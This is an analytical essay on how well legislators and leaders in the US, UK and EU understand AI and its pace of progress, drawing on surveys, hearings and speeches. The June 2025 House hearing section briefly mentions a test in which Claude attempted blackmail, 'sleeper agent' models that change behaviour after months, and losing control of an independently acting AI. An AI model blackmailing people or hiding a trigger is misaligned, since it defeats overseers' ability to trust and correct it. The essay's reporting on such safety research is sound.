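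HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* describes a separate poll of congressional aides, with questions mainly about who should regulate AI. The main result was that 57% wanted a mixture of federal and state rules, according to Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), which also puts the average age of congressional aides at 27. BriefGlance's *Congressional Aides Prefer Hybrid AI Regulation Over Federal Preemption* reports that more than half of the aides use AI tools regularly, and that senior Republican policy aides use them most.

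A third survey in Washington, by the public affairs firm Avoq, produced a far higher figure: 96% of the city's "policy insiders" use AI every day, according to Agility PR Solutions' headline on the results. The three surveys reached different people and asked about different habits. Someone who uses AI daily to tidy up emails can truthfully say that it has never informed their views. None of the surveys shows what senators know about AI.

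### How far to trust a self-rating

In April 2023, reporters asked members of Congress to rate their understanding of AI from one to ten. Fox News' *AI stumps some in Congress, lawmakers say its a problem* lists the answers. Senator Cynthia Lummis gave herself 1.5, and Representative Nancy Mace said "eight or nine". Representative Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree, gave himself a five and added, "There's a lot I don't know." Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska also gave himself a five, because he had read a couple of books.

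These self-ratings are hard to compare because the legislators may have judged themselves against different people. Lieu and Bacon gave themselves the same score, and Mace scored herself nearly twice as high as Lieu, but Lieu was presumably comparing himself with computer scientists, while others may have been comparing themselves with colleagues. Mace's eight may have been accurate, but there is no way to tell without a test. The same is true of the 23% of MPs who said they understood AI's implications.

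A self-rating does show whether people feel they need help. Rosa DeLauro, the most senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, told Axios that she needs a "primer on AI". A politician who says that will probably accept a briefing, but one who is wrongly confident may not.

As in the IST survey, the legislators most interested in AI are probably the most likely to reply, which makes the legislature as a whole look better informed than it is. Self-ratings can also be too low, because some politicians are modest and others claim ignorance to avoid taking a position.

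The answers also go out of date, and AI has changed more since 2023 than most poll subjects. An MP who truthfully said in May 2023 that they knew what AI could do was familiar with GPT-4, which completed four-minute software tasks half the time. If they have learned nothing since, they may still feel well informed and rate their knowledge highly, despite having a poor grasp of how fast AI is developing.

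No survey seems to have tested legislators' factual knowledge of AI. Hale reported in *The next few months and years will be pivotal* that many British technology workers surveyed by the consultancy Teneo doubted that politicians understand AI. Such outside opinions are a weak substitute for testing legislators, since most of those workers have presumably never discussed AI with an MP.

Anthropic's August 2026 questionnaire could serve as a first test of legislators' knowledge, and their answers could be compared with those of Anthropic's staff and the American public. Finding politicians willing to take the test would be harder than writing it, because the press might report their results. Keeping responses anonymous, as the Ohio poll did, would help.

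### Senators who have never tried AI

In *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Axios reporters Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) asked politicians directly whether they use AI. More than two dozen members of Congress and governors said they never had or rarely did. Several hold some of the most powerful posts in Congress. Roger Wicker, who answered "Heavens no," chairs the Senate committee that oversees the armed forces.

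The reporters also found enthusiasts of about the same age. *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* (Bobic and Larreal, 2026) had described another, Senator Angus King, in April. During a hearing with the energy secretary, King took out his phone and asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude for figures on wind and solar capacity.

| Politician | Age | Post | Own account of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
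| James Risch | 83 | Chair, Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Does not use it |
| Rosa DeLauro | 83 | Senior Democrat, House Appropriations Committee | Does not use it |
| Roger Wicker | 75 | Chair, Senate Armed Services Committee | Does not use it |
| Frank Pallone | 74 | Senior Democrat, House Energy and Commerce Committee | Thinks he never has |
| Angus King | 82 | Senator for Maine | Uses it "all the time" |
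| Bobby Scott | 79 | Senior Democrat, House Education and Workforce Committee | Uses it every day |
| Don Beyer | 76 | Representative for Virginia | Prefers Claude; studied for a master's degree in machine learning |
| John Hickenlooper | 74 | Senator for Colorado | Uses it "for everything" |

Hickenlooper is a year younger than Wicker, and King is a year younger than Risch, so age can't be the whole explanation. Not all the abstainers are old, either. Andy Beshear, the 48-year-old governor of Kentucky, says he only reads the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Mike Johnson, the 54-year-old Speaker of the House, said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI. The NOTUS account that describes King gives the Senate's median age as 64.7 and says younger members are often quicker to take up technology and know more about it. That is a reporter's judgement and may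 be right in general, but nobody has published figures on AI use by age in Congress.

The two dozen people reporters interviewed are about 4% of the country's governors and members of Congress, and they are not a random sample. The anonymous Republican senator who told Axios that the number of users in the Senate is "not very high" was guessing about colleagues. The interviews do show that some people with a great deal of influence over AI policy have never knowingly tried AI.

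Some legislators encounter AI without seeking it out. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse said he doesn't think he uses AI, except that Google "kicks off an AI thing" when he searches. Senator Susan Collins doesn't look for it, but it appears on her phone. Representative Maxine Waters of California couldn't remember whether she had ever used it. People who search the web in 2026 often see text that AI wrote, so a politician who says they have never used AI probably means they have never deliberately asked a chatbot for something.

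Legislators who have never used AI themselves may well have offices that do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes members and aides using AI to draft amendments and speeches, sort letters from constituents, and prepare questions for hearings. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, which does not rely on members' own accounts, also concludes that adoption is wide. Decker set out to determine, among other things, whether members or their staff were responsible for it.

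British MPs are similarly divided. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, Mike Reader, a Labour MP who receives over 500 emails a week, said many colleagues use ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches. Charlotte Nichols, also Labour, avoids it in her own work and called herself "a bit of a Luddite". Reader and his staff listen for phrases ChatGPT often uses, such as "I rise to speak". PoliticsHome counted 601 uses of that phrase in Parliament in roughly the first eight months of 2025, compared with 227 in the same period of 2023.

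The count is suggestive, and it doesn't depend on what MPs admit. But the 2024 election brought in hundreds of new members, who may open their speeches more formally than longer-serving MPs do. The phrase also doesn't show whether the MP or a researcher typed the request.

### Does a leader have to use AI to grasp its pace?

Critics told Otterbein and colleagues that politicians cannot grasp how fast AI is changing unless they use it. One House Democrat said that anyone overseeing the technology must use it regularly. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, made the milder claim that experience with AI "helps" when writing laws about it.

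The milder claim is easy to accept, because using a model is a quick way to gain current knowledge and can guard against both hype and complacency. King says he is careful with Claude's analysis, a habit he probably learned by using it. The anonymous Republican senator thought unfamiliarity had contributed to several colleagues' knee-jerk hostility to AI. This is only one politician's opinion of others, but people do tend to fear machines less after seeing them make silly mistakes.

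The stronger claim rests on a confusion between how good AI is and how fast it is improving. A senator can learn what today's model does from one session with a chatbot, but learning how fast AI is improving takes at least two observations of the same kind of task, some time apart. Regular users do make such observations, which may partly explain why Anthropic's staff expect more of AI in 2030 than the public does.

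Legislators can also learn how fast AI is improving by comparing test scores from two dates, which doesn't require using a chatbot. A legislator who had seen only the ARC-AGI-2 scores from May 2025 and November 2026 would know more about the pace of AI than a colleague who had used ChatGPT every day for a month. Tim Kaine, a Democratic senator from Virginia who has read a lot about AI, similarly argued to Axios that he doesn't need to use the technology to legislate on it.

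Using AI constantly does not make people good at forecasting its progress, as Cotra's January forecasts showed. Most of the Ohio legislators who answered the poll use AI at work, but many of them had no view on how far government should use it. No published study compares what legislators who use AI know about it with what those who don't use it know, so the critics' claim is plausible but unproven.

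After Pallone's interview, his spokesperson sent Axios a statement that people "don't need to do drugs like heroin to know they should be regulated". The spokesperson added that legislators don't have to spend all day talking to chatbots to know that the technology is dangerous and needs reining in.

This is a good answer to the House Democrat. Legislators set rules for aircraft and nuclear reactors without operating either, and nobody expects them to. Personal use of AI adds little to the decision whether to regulate it at all. The local officials CivicPulse surveyed moved 18 points towards regulation in a year when, as far as Hatz and colleagues could tell, they felt no better prepared than before.

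The comparison is weaker on pace. Heroin is the same drug it was when Pallone entered Congress, so a law based on old knowledge of it still fits, but a law based on knowledge of GPT-4 may not fit GPT-6.2 Astra. Legislators can also leave the details of drug policy to doctors and toxicologists, who have decades of evidence and a settled vocabulary. Pallone's argument therefore depends on Congress having people who do for AI what toxicologists do for drugs, and on members listening to them. Pallone also assumes that AI is dangerous, which a better-informed legislature would want to examine.

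### What light use teaches

Some of the politicians who say they rarely use AI have seen it in its least impressive forms. The only AI that Kaine said he was "kind of familiar with" was a tool that summarises email chains, and he said it often gets them wrong. Beshear and Whitehouse have seen Google's search summaries. A company that adds a summary to every web search needs a fast, cheap model, which is rarely its best. Someone who judged AI by these features could easily decide that the excitement was overdone.

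People who deliberately use AI often use it mostly for simple tasks. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant*, Senator Ben Ray Luján described asking the free version of ChatGPT about food and his health, and Cory Booker said he uses chatbots where he used to use Google. A trainer who teaches congressional staff to use AI told the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) that one of the most common early uses was thinking up acronyms for bill names.

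There's nothing wrong with this, but it hides progress, because chatbots could already answer most short questions in 2025 and had little room to improve on them. The table uses METR's formula for a model's chance of success to show the size of the effect. It compares GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, with GPT-6 Astra, which has a horizon of 40 hours. For both models, $\beta$, the steepness of the curve, is set to about 0.6, the value implied by METR's March figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

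| Length of the task for a person | GPT-5 (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 88% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 62% | 90% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 72% |

A senator who asked ten five-minute questions would expect about one failure from the older model and probably none from the newer one, and might attribute the difference to luck. On day-long tasks, the newer model's success rate is more than double the older one's. These numbers are only an illustration, because METR's tasks are mostly in software, unlike a question about solar capacity, and METR changed its tasks between the two measurements. But whatever the exact figures, people who give AI only easy work will notice little improvement, however fast the models are advancing.

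Light use can also lead people to expect too much. A minister who has watched a chatbot write a passable speech in seconds may conclude that it could run a benefits office, but none of the models that Epoch AI tried on its own office work met its standard for employees. A short session is unlikely to reveal such limits because it rarely includes a task long enough for the model to lose track of what it is doing.

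Senate rules make the problem worse. FedScoop obtained a notice from the Senate Sergeant at Arms, whose department runs the chamber's computer systems, approving Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each Senate employee can have a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT. The Senate still bars agents, which are AI systems that open files, run programs and carry out long jobs by themselves. Its policy rules out any tool that can access internal drives and email on its own, including Anthropic's Claude Code (Chen, 2026, *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*).

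The security concern is reasonable because of what such a tool could do with a senator's correspondence. But McDaniel (2026) notes in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that these advanced tools are at the centre of the debate over AI safety and regulation. The long tasks on which AI has improved most are largely work for agents. Senate offices are therefore using a different kind of AI from the kind senators are considering laws about.

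A more useful exercise would be to give the same long task, such as comparing every state's AI laws, to a year-old model and a current one, then read the results side by side. A member could do that in an afternoon with an aide's help, though a Senate aide would not have the tools best suited to the job.

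## What leaders have said in public about advanced AI

Few politicians would agree to take a test on AI, and many would never answer a survey, but almost all of them speak in public, so researchers can study their speeches, posts and questions to witnesses. To measure how seriously politicians take advanced AI, a researcher has to collect these statements, decide what counts as taking it seriously, score each politician, and check the scores against the judgement of people who have read the same material. The most ambitious attempt for Congress included very little of this checking.

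### Scoring every member of Congress

An informal study from January 16, 2026, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), covered every sitting member of Congress. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about AI as a threat to humanity, and how much they saw AI as a contest with China. The author compared the scores with a standard measure of how liberal or conservative each member is. The study cost about $300.

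Claude found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them out of the charts. The author judged that roughly 20 of the rest took AGI seriously, listing ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent Bernie Sanders. The AGI scores show no obvious pattern by ideology. Party mattered more on the other two scales. The members who worried most about a threat to humanity were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk about AI only in terms of China.

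Some of the quotations behind the list are strong evidence. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, expects a new species more intelligent than humans within our lifetime. Other evidence is weak. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was included for saying that AI would probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which someone who expected nothing like AGI could also say. Dan Crenshaw of Texas was included because he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI. Adam Schiff is missing from the list, though by September he was warning that the country was hurtling towards AGI. He may have changed his mind in the intervening eight months, or Claude may have missed something.

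The author spot-checked some scores and found them reasonable, but warned that they were noisy. No second person coded the statements, so nobody knows how often GPT-4o was wrong, and the count depends heavily on that. Suppose that $T$ of the $N$ members with statements really do take AGI seriously in public. If the scorer recognises a share $s$ of them and wrongly adds a share $f$ of everyone else, the number it reports is

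$$n = sT + f(N - T)$$

Here $N$ is about 384 and $n$ is about 20. A scorer that recognised 90% of the members who should be counted and wrongly added 4% of the rest would report 20 if the true number were 5. A scorer that recognised only half of them and wrongly added 1% of the rest would report 20 if the true number were 33. Both would classify roughly 95% of members correctly, so we couldn't tell them apart with a few spot checks.

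Leaving the 151 silent members off a chart is reasonable, but the study also treats them as unaware or unconvinced when it concludes that awareness of AGI is "not widespread." If all of them privately took AGI seriously, the share of Congress that did so would be 32% instead of 4%. That is far-fetched, but a member who works on farming or veterans' affairs may have few occasions to talk about AI.

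Politicians may also leave the subject to others. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read opinion articles on AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. In preliminary results, they found that academics were steering the debate while politicians were relatively quiet. This does not suggest that the politicians disagreed with the academics.

### Counting speeches

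In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched the speeches for terms related to AI and automation in many languages and found 19,411 matches. They then used one of Google's Gemini models to identify which of those speeches dealt with AI and work.

A human coder independently judged 538 of the speeches, and the model agreed on 97.8%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.947. On another 190 speeches, which the researchers picked to be difficult, agreement with a second coder fell to 85.8% and kappa to 0.679. A scorer would probably do worse at judging whether a senator believes in AGI, which is much less clear-cut than whether a speech mentions jobs.

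The share of speeches containing the search terms rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026. The search was deliberately broad, so some of those speeches were hardly about AI. The figure also measures only attention, so an MP who praises a chatbot for farmers counts as much as one who fears superintelligence.

Nobody seems to have published a count of "AGI" or "superintelligence" in the records of Congress or any other parliament. Such a count would be harder to interpret in the United States since September, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order that renamed AI. The order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, but the president has since called anyone who uses the old term "the enemy", and some of his supporters in Congress may adopt the new one. A researcher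 who finds "super intelligence" in a speech from November 2026 will need context to tell whether the speaker meant a machine that outthinks humanity or software used by the tax office.

### Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024

Questions at hearings are more informative than isolated quotations because they show how politicians respond to experts. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. It mainly criticizes senators for repeating the industry's hopes without its qualifications. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that his current systems could not. At the next hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

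That is a lapse, and it makes AI sound more advanced than the witness had claimed. But Leach uses selected examples, doesn't count how often senators did this, and writes from the view that companies exaggerate what AI can do. In one of the examples, Senator Dick Durbin was more careful. He began his list of benefits with "I've heard of the potential", which presented them as claims he had heard.

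According to Leach, Senator Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". Blumenthal nevertheless said there would be no pause in development, and compared the industry to a gold rush.

### The June 2025 hearing

The most discussed hearing on AGI took place on June 25, 2025, before the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows fourteen members questioning three witnesses: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI; and Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank.

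Much of the session was about chips, electricity and beating China, but half of the members who spoke went well beyond that.

| Member | Party and state | What they raised |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Democrat, Illinois | A bill to require AGI to obey the law and share human values |
| Neal Dunn | Republican, Florida | Whether to worry about a test in which Claude attempted blackmail |
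| Dusty Johnson | Republican, South Dakota | Whether getting safety right would cost the United States the race |
| Ritchie Torres | Democrat, New York | Whether the race to superintelligence resembles the Manhattan Project |
| Jill Tokuda | Democrat, Hawaii | Whether a state could lose control of an AI that then acts independently |
| Nathaniel Moran | Republican, Texas | AI that does its own research, and where to draw a red line for China |
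| Ro Khanna | Democrat, California | Whether outside checks on high-risk AI should be compulsory, and how soon tests are needed |

Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* concluded that such questions came from "people who seem to actually understand the technology". Moran's question comes closest to earning that praise. He explained that in modern AI no programmer writes each rule and "the system itself effectively writes the rules". He then asked about AI that carries out AI research, the development most likely to change the speed of everything else. Tokuda also asked a good question, because it applied to American AI as well as Chinese AI, but she ran out of time and had to request a written answer.

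Others understood the general idea but not the details. Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of humans fighting a rogue AI army, which he introduced as *The Matrix*, and then gave a workable definition of AGI. Dunn was unsure which company's model had attempted the blackmail, naming both ChatGPT and Claude, and said he did not claim to be an expert. Clark told him not to worry, because companies publish their safety research. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could act one way for six months and another way afterwards. Clark said it could, and that such "sleeper agents" were very hard to find. Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

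The members did less well on the pace of AI. Clark opened by saying that "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, might be possible to build by late 2026 or early 2027. No member asked what evidence he had, how confident he was, or how his company's earlier forecasts had turned out. Clark later told Seth Moulton of Massachusetts that very powerful systems would arrive within "single-digit years". He told Tokuda that a serious conversation about their effects on society would be needed in about three or four years. The three statements are consistent if the effects arrive later than the systems, but they imply very different timetables for Congress, and no member asked him about the difference.

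Khanna came nearest, asking when standard tests had to be ready. Clark said ideally within a year, so that they would be in place before he expected powerful AI to arrive. Clark stood to gain commercially if people believed his products were powerful, though he was also inviting more government testing of them.

Members also drew on what the company had already told them. Krishnamoorthi asked about an experiment in which Claude guessed what was missing from a diary, and said he knew of it from a previous meeting with Clark. Dunn had learned about the blackmail test from Clark's newsletter. Some members had therefore absorbed what a frontier company wanted them to know and drawn their own conclusions from it, but their questions don't establish that they could have judged the company's forecast for themselves.

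The House hearing was also unusual for its attention to safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* found that catastrophic risk was barely mentioned when senators questioned AI executives a month earlier. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* opened its account of the House hearing with members' questions about balancing speed and safety, and added that both parties were adamant that America must lead.

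### The April 2026 roundtable

Ten months later, on April 16, 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees held a roundtable that was supposed to be about prosperity. In *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026), Rep. Eric Burlison's office said it would cover growth, productivity and military dominance. Burlison's opening statement kept to that plan, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Burlison Opens Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence and American Prosperity* (2026).

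*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by Rep. Dave Min's office, reproduces a news account of a meeting where members of Congress discussed AI with a panel. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for the effects of AI. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the youngest member of Congress, had no faith that Congress would pass sensible rules, and imagined the house on fire ten years later.

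Many of the questions were about existing problems. James Walkinshaw of Virginia worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots, and William Timmons of South Carolina asked about pornographic images made with a real person's likeness. Burlison, one of the roughly 20 members whom the January study counted as taking AGI seriously, compared a panellist's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms, which is a reason to doubt the study's assessment of him.

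Several members worried openly about Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had recently announced but limited access to because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. The announcement had evidently reached people who do not follow the research. It's harder to say whether they learned anything from it about the rate of progress, because one model is only one data point.

The news account includes no questions about when any of this might happen. Robert Atkinson, one of the experts and the founder of the think tank ITIF, responded to the members' fears by saying, "I don't think it's going to kill us," and recommended serious federal funding for safety research. His prepared remarks, ITIF's *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), focused on a productivity gain of one percentage point a year, which would make the economy 22% larger by 2045. That would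 be a useful but gradual change over two decades, and it is hard to reconcile with the other session's testimony about a country of geniuses in a data centre by 2027.

### Presidents and ministers

President Trump's remarks on AI have moved from admitting ignorance to confident reassurance. Reuters' *'Taking over the world'* (2025) reports that he went off script at a reception for business leaders in England in September 2025. He said that AI was taking over the world and that he hoped the technology bosses knew what they were doing, because he did not.

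A year later Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen", according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The day before, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly agreed with him. Trump accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics. Eight days later he again dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse and said that robots would not be attacking people any time soon, as paraphrased in *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) by Raw Story, an outlet hostile to him. The following day he announced the new name for AI at the United Nations and promised to encourage the technology, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). He also rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme"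 to control it, according to Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026).

In these statements, Trump reveals a good deal about what he wants but little about how fast he thinks AI is improving. A person can dismiss the risk of catastrophe and still expect extraordinary machines within a few years. His remark that "whoever wins AI wins" makes sense only if he thinks the winner would gain a lot. But he doesn't say in any of these remarks when he expects someone to win or what the winner would have built.

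Vice-President JD Vance's best-known statement on AI, his speech at the Paris summit in February 2025, also concerned priorities. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, recalled that Vance had sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Michael Kratsios runs the White House science office and was defending the administration's policy, so he had reason to present the speech as a turning point. Vance could have wanted to talk about opportunity whether he expected AI to advance quickly or slowly.

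The British government has been more careful. In January 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, gave a written answer to a question about safety mechanisms for AGI. Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI, but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". The government was preparing for "the possibility of very rapid AI progress", with effects on society and national security, and was relying on its AI Security Institute, which tests AI, for evidence about the risks.

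This is a sound position for a government that doesn't know how fast AI will advance, and it covers loss of control as well as weapons. But it commits Narayan to very little, because it gives no probability or year and would be right whether AGI arrived in 2027 or never.

Americans debating how China's top leaders view AI rely heavily on inference. Beall told the June 2025 hearing that he had watched Xi Jinping's New Year address from his Pentagon office in 2018 and noticed a book on machine learning, Pedro Domingos's *The Master Algorithm*, on the shelf behind Xi. He took it as "a very clear sign" that the leadership was serious about AI. The book may well have been a deliberate signal, since a president's televised bookshelf is meant to be seen, but it doesn't show how soon Xi expected AI to advance.

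At the same hearing, Krishnamoorthi said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, but he cited no Chinese statement or plan. Mahnken said he suspected that nobody in China was having a parallel conversation about AI's risks. Neither remark is evidence of what Xi thinks about the pace of AI, though American politicians base arguments about speed on claims like these.

### Why statements and beliefs differ

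A politician may expect AGI soon and keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. An opinion piece in TIME in October 2024 said Washington had mostly dismissed AGI as marketing hype or a metaphor. Members of Congress who did speak about it often began defensively. Blumenthal called AGI "very far from science fiction", and Sanders said that the science-fiction fear of AI running the world was not as outrageous as people had thought. Their remarks suggest they expected listeners to see the subject as science fiction. The fear of ridicule has probably eased since heads of AI companies began asking for a slowdown, so a rise in public statements between 2024 and 2026 could partly reflect a greater willingness to speak rather than new beliefs.

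Someone else may also have written a leader's words. British civil servants normally draft written answers, so Narayan's answer is better evidence of his department's view than of his own. Members of Congress read out questions their staff have prepared. Decker found that the use of AI in congressional speeches and bills spreads largely as staff move between offices. AI-written speeches were also more socially progressive than the members' ideology would predict. If using a chatbot can shift the politics of a speech without the member intending it, it can presumably also shift how worried the speech sounds about AI.

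The same problem affects other legislatures. By 2026 more than 15% of British motions and more than 9% of Swedish ones contained at least one paragraph written by AI, according to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026). The figures come from software that looks for features typical of AI writing, and an AI-written paragraph can still match a politician's views. Still, researchers who use one model to collect politicians' statements and another to score them will sometimes be scoring text that AI wrote. Unscripted remarks are safer evidence, which is a reason to give Trump's aside in England more weight than a White House fact sheet.

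Competition with China gives politicians a motive to exaggerate. Torres told the June 2025 hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Minutes later, he used the race to argue against repealing clean energy tax credits. Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, used it to bring up a freeze on state AI laws, and Tokuda used it to oppose cuts to federal agencies. Each was already involved in the dispute they raised. Torres may sincerely expect superintelligence, or he may mainly see it as a strong new argument for clean energy, but the transcript doesn't show which.

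The framing can also crowd out other concerns that members heard. In a letter the same week, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, described a "new Cold War" with AI at its centre, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *The US Must Win the AI Race*. Carson, an Indiana Democrat who had taken part in the first hearing, said while opening another hearing on China a year later that the lesson of the first was that "the stakes of the AI competition with China could not be higher". His summary left out loss of control, which had taken up some of the most memorable minutes of the first hearing.

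Yet the same rivalry can lead politicians to understate what they believe. Trump said that he did not want to lose America's lead, and calling AI dangerous gives others an argument for slowing down. A leader determined to stay ahead therefore has reason to dismiss the warnings publicly, even if some of them seem plausible in private. Holding office may have a similar effect. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI's effect on work as an opportunity, even after allowing for ideology, country and year. They did not follow the same politicians into and out of power, so holding office may not be the cause. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the alarm of Democrats in 2026, or the calm of Republicans in the White House, directly reflects what they expect.

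A dated forecast would be harder to explain away, because it can be proved wrong. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made one in 2025, but few leaders of her rank have done so. None of the 14 members who spoke at the June 2025 hearing gave their own estimate of the year AGI would arrive. Blumenthal came close in September 2024, when he told his subcommittee that "one to three years has been the latest prediction", but he was repeating someone else's forecast.

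## The criticism that leaders expect too much of AI too soon

Some critics accuse leaders of believing that AI is advancing faster than it is, the opposite of the mistake Schiff suspected. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, the researcher and media artist Salvaggio (2025) asked why policymakers act as if it were. The critics argue that most AI researchers doubt that AGI is near, but AI companies gain from saying that it is, because investors are paying for that promise. They say political leaders repeat the companies' claims, and governments then plan for a machine that may never exist while neglecting the harm AI does now. Some of these claims are supported by much better evidence than others.

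### A survey about methods, not dates

For the first step, Salvaggio relies on a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The society published it in March 2025 with a panel's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

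The question was whether building bigger versions of existing systems would lead to AGI, and it didn't mention a date. A researcher who thought AGI needed one new idea, and expected somebody to have it within a year, would answer "unlikely", as would one who thought AGI was a century away. Salvaggio also quotes the finding that 77% would put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. That is a view about what researchers should do, and someone who feared that AGI was close might hold it most strongly.

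The Decoder reports that 67% of respondents came from universities, and a note by the researcher Teun van der Weij puts the corporate share at 19%, which means few respondents can have worked on frontier models. The first step has better support from surveys that did ask for a date. They mostly put AGI around the middle of the century, although such forecasts have recently underestimated the speed of AI progress on specific tests.

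Salvaggio is more persuasive about definitions. He discusses an interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, described AGI in several different ways. They started with a system that could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last description could include a calculator. If a leader says AGI is two years away without choosing one of these definitions, nobody can check the forecast.

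### Yann LeCun's evidence to British parliamentarians

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, doubts that today's models will lead to human-level AI but expects AI to change a great deal soon. On January 26, 2026, about a month after leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, he gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, an informal group of MPs and peers. The group's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) reproduces what he said.

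LeCun warned that it was "very dangerous to extrapolate" from current systems and imagine that future AI would just be a more powerful version of them. He said large language models handle text but are not suited to the real world of video, sensors and robots. He also predicted a revolution "over the next few years" in which AI would understand the physical world as generally as it now handles language.

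The law firm CMS, which sits on the group's advisory board, took notes on the discussion that followed. According to those notes, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), LeCun said that AI was still very far from matching human intelligence and that its command of language fools people. He compared worrying about superintelligence now to worrying about turbojets in 1915. The first jet aircraft flew 24 years later, in 1939, so a literal reading of the comparison, which he probably didn't intend, would put superintelligence at about 2050.

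The group's report concluded that most speakers saw AGI and superintelligence as longer-term concerns. There were only five speakers. Four were a quantum physicist, a professor who applies machine learning to medicine, the head of AI at an industrial software company, and a lawyer, none of whom worked for a company that builds frontier models. If the group had invited Jack Clark, who had told Congress seven months earlier that powerful AI might be possible by early 2027, the MPs might have left with a very different impression.

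LeCun also had a commercial interest. He told the group that AI for the real world was "kind of the purpose of the company I'm building", so he stood to gain if people came to see language models as a dead end, while Clark had the opposite interest. A financial motive is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not make a forecast wrong. A parliament that ignored everyone with a stake would hear from few people who have built such systems.

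### Von der Leyen's forecast for 2026

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, is the critics' best example of a leader repeating what companies say. In *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), given at the Bletchley Park summit, she said she did not know how soon machines would be able to reason. She added that some people said five years and others disagreed.

Eighteen months later, on May 20, 2025, she said in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025) that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The new expectation was "already next year", meaning 2026.

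In her speech, von der Leyen complained that the EU commits 90% of its budget in advance, and she used AI to show how quickly plans go out of date. She also said nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. That is a good argument for a flexible budget even without the date.

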